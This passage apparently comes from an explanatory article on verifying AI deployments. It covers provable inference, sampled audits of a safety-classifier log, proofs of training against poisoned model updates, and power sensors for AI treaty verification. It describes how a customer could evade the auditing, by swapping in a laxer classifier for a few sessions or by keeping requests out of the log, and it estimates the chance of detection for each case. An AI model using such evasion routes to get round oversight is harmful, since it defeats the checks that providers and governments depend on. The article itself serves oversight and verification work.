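FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November, hides the weights. In *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second on one H100 and that checking a proof takes about 17 seconds. The team wrote formal, computer-checked proofs for the protocol but doesn't promise that the running code matches it exactly. According to Solberg, each FlashProve proof checks only one token by default, and an optional mode checks a whole reply against a looser standard.

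Both systems also require the customer to run a slightly different model. Ordinary AI chips round their calculations in ways that vary from run to run, so the provers replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. In Solberg's test of the 32-billion-parameter model, the two versions chose the same next token 86.3 percent of the time. Whole-number versions of two other models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic, so the difference may not matter much in practice.

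At these costs, nobody would prove every request on a busy network, but proving a sample might be affordable. If proving a request costs 72 times as much as answering it, proving one in a thousand adds about 7 percent to the bill. The auditor would choose the requests after receiving the log's fingerprint, when it was too late to change the log. If the customer had secretly replaced the classifier with a laxer one for 1 percent of a million sessions, a random sample of 1,000 would almost certainly include some of them. If the customer had replaced it only for the 20 prohibited sessions, the chance that the sample included any of them would be about 2 percent.

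To check one of these proofs, the auditor also has to know the prompt and the answer, which are secret on a classified network. A more ambitious system could prove the monthly count itself by showing that the approved classifier had scored every entry in the log and flagged 5,018 of them, without revealing any entry. Classifiers can be much smaller than the models they monitor, which would reduce the computation needed for the proof. But no proof can cover a request that never entered the log, so someone would still have to establish that no request could reach the model without being logged.

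Researchers are also working on proofs of training. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) tested a zero-knowledge version on models of up to 13 billion parameters. For the largest model, the main proving step took 131 seconds for a 512-token challenge. A mature version might ease the government's fear of a "poisoned" update, because a supplier could show, without handing over the training data, that it had trained the new model by the procedure it declared.

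An auditor who has a copy of the model can check its answers with less computation. *TOPLOC* records small fingerprints of a model's internal calculations, which someone else can later check using a fraction of the original computation. The auditor could also rerun a sample of requests and compare the answers, provided the software controls rounding differences well enough that the same model gives matching answers.

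### What research on AI treaties adds

Much of this technology was built to let users check which model a company was running. Researchers who study treaties between rival states face a situation more like a classified deployment, because the party under suspicion owns the machines. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that its proofs could also help check whether developers comply with rules on the pace of AI development.

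Little of this has gone beyond prototypes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) mentions one pilot, in which the UK AI Security Institute used confidential computing to run safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software. The pilot tested a model, so it offers little evidence of how a government would react to software that monitored its staff.

According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, signed statements from hardware are probably not enough on their own when a hostile state controls the data centre. Some treaty researchers are therefore developing sensors that measure power use from outside the chips. These measurements could show that a site was running many more chips than it had declared. They are too coarse to reveal a prompt, which makes them easier for a suspicious host to accept.

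A power sensor would help a provider detect undeclared machines, which attestation does not cover. It would work best in a building used only for AI. In a government data centre that also ran weather models and processed satellite imagery, extra power use would be weak evidence of undeclared AI machines.

States also have a reason to accept inspection, because each gets to inspect the other in return. The Department of War lacks that reason, and a provider can offer it only the model itself in exchange.
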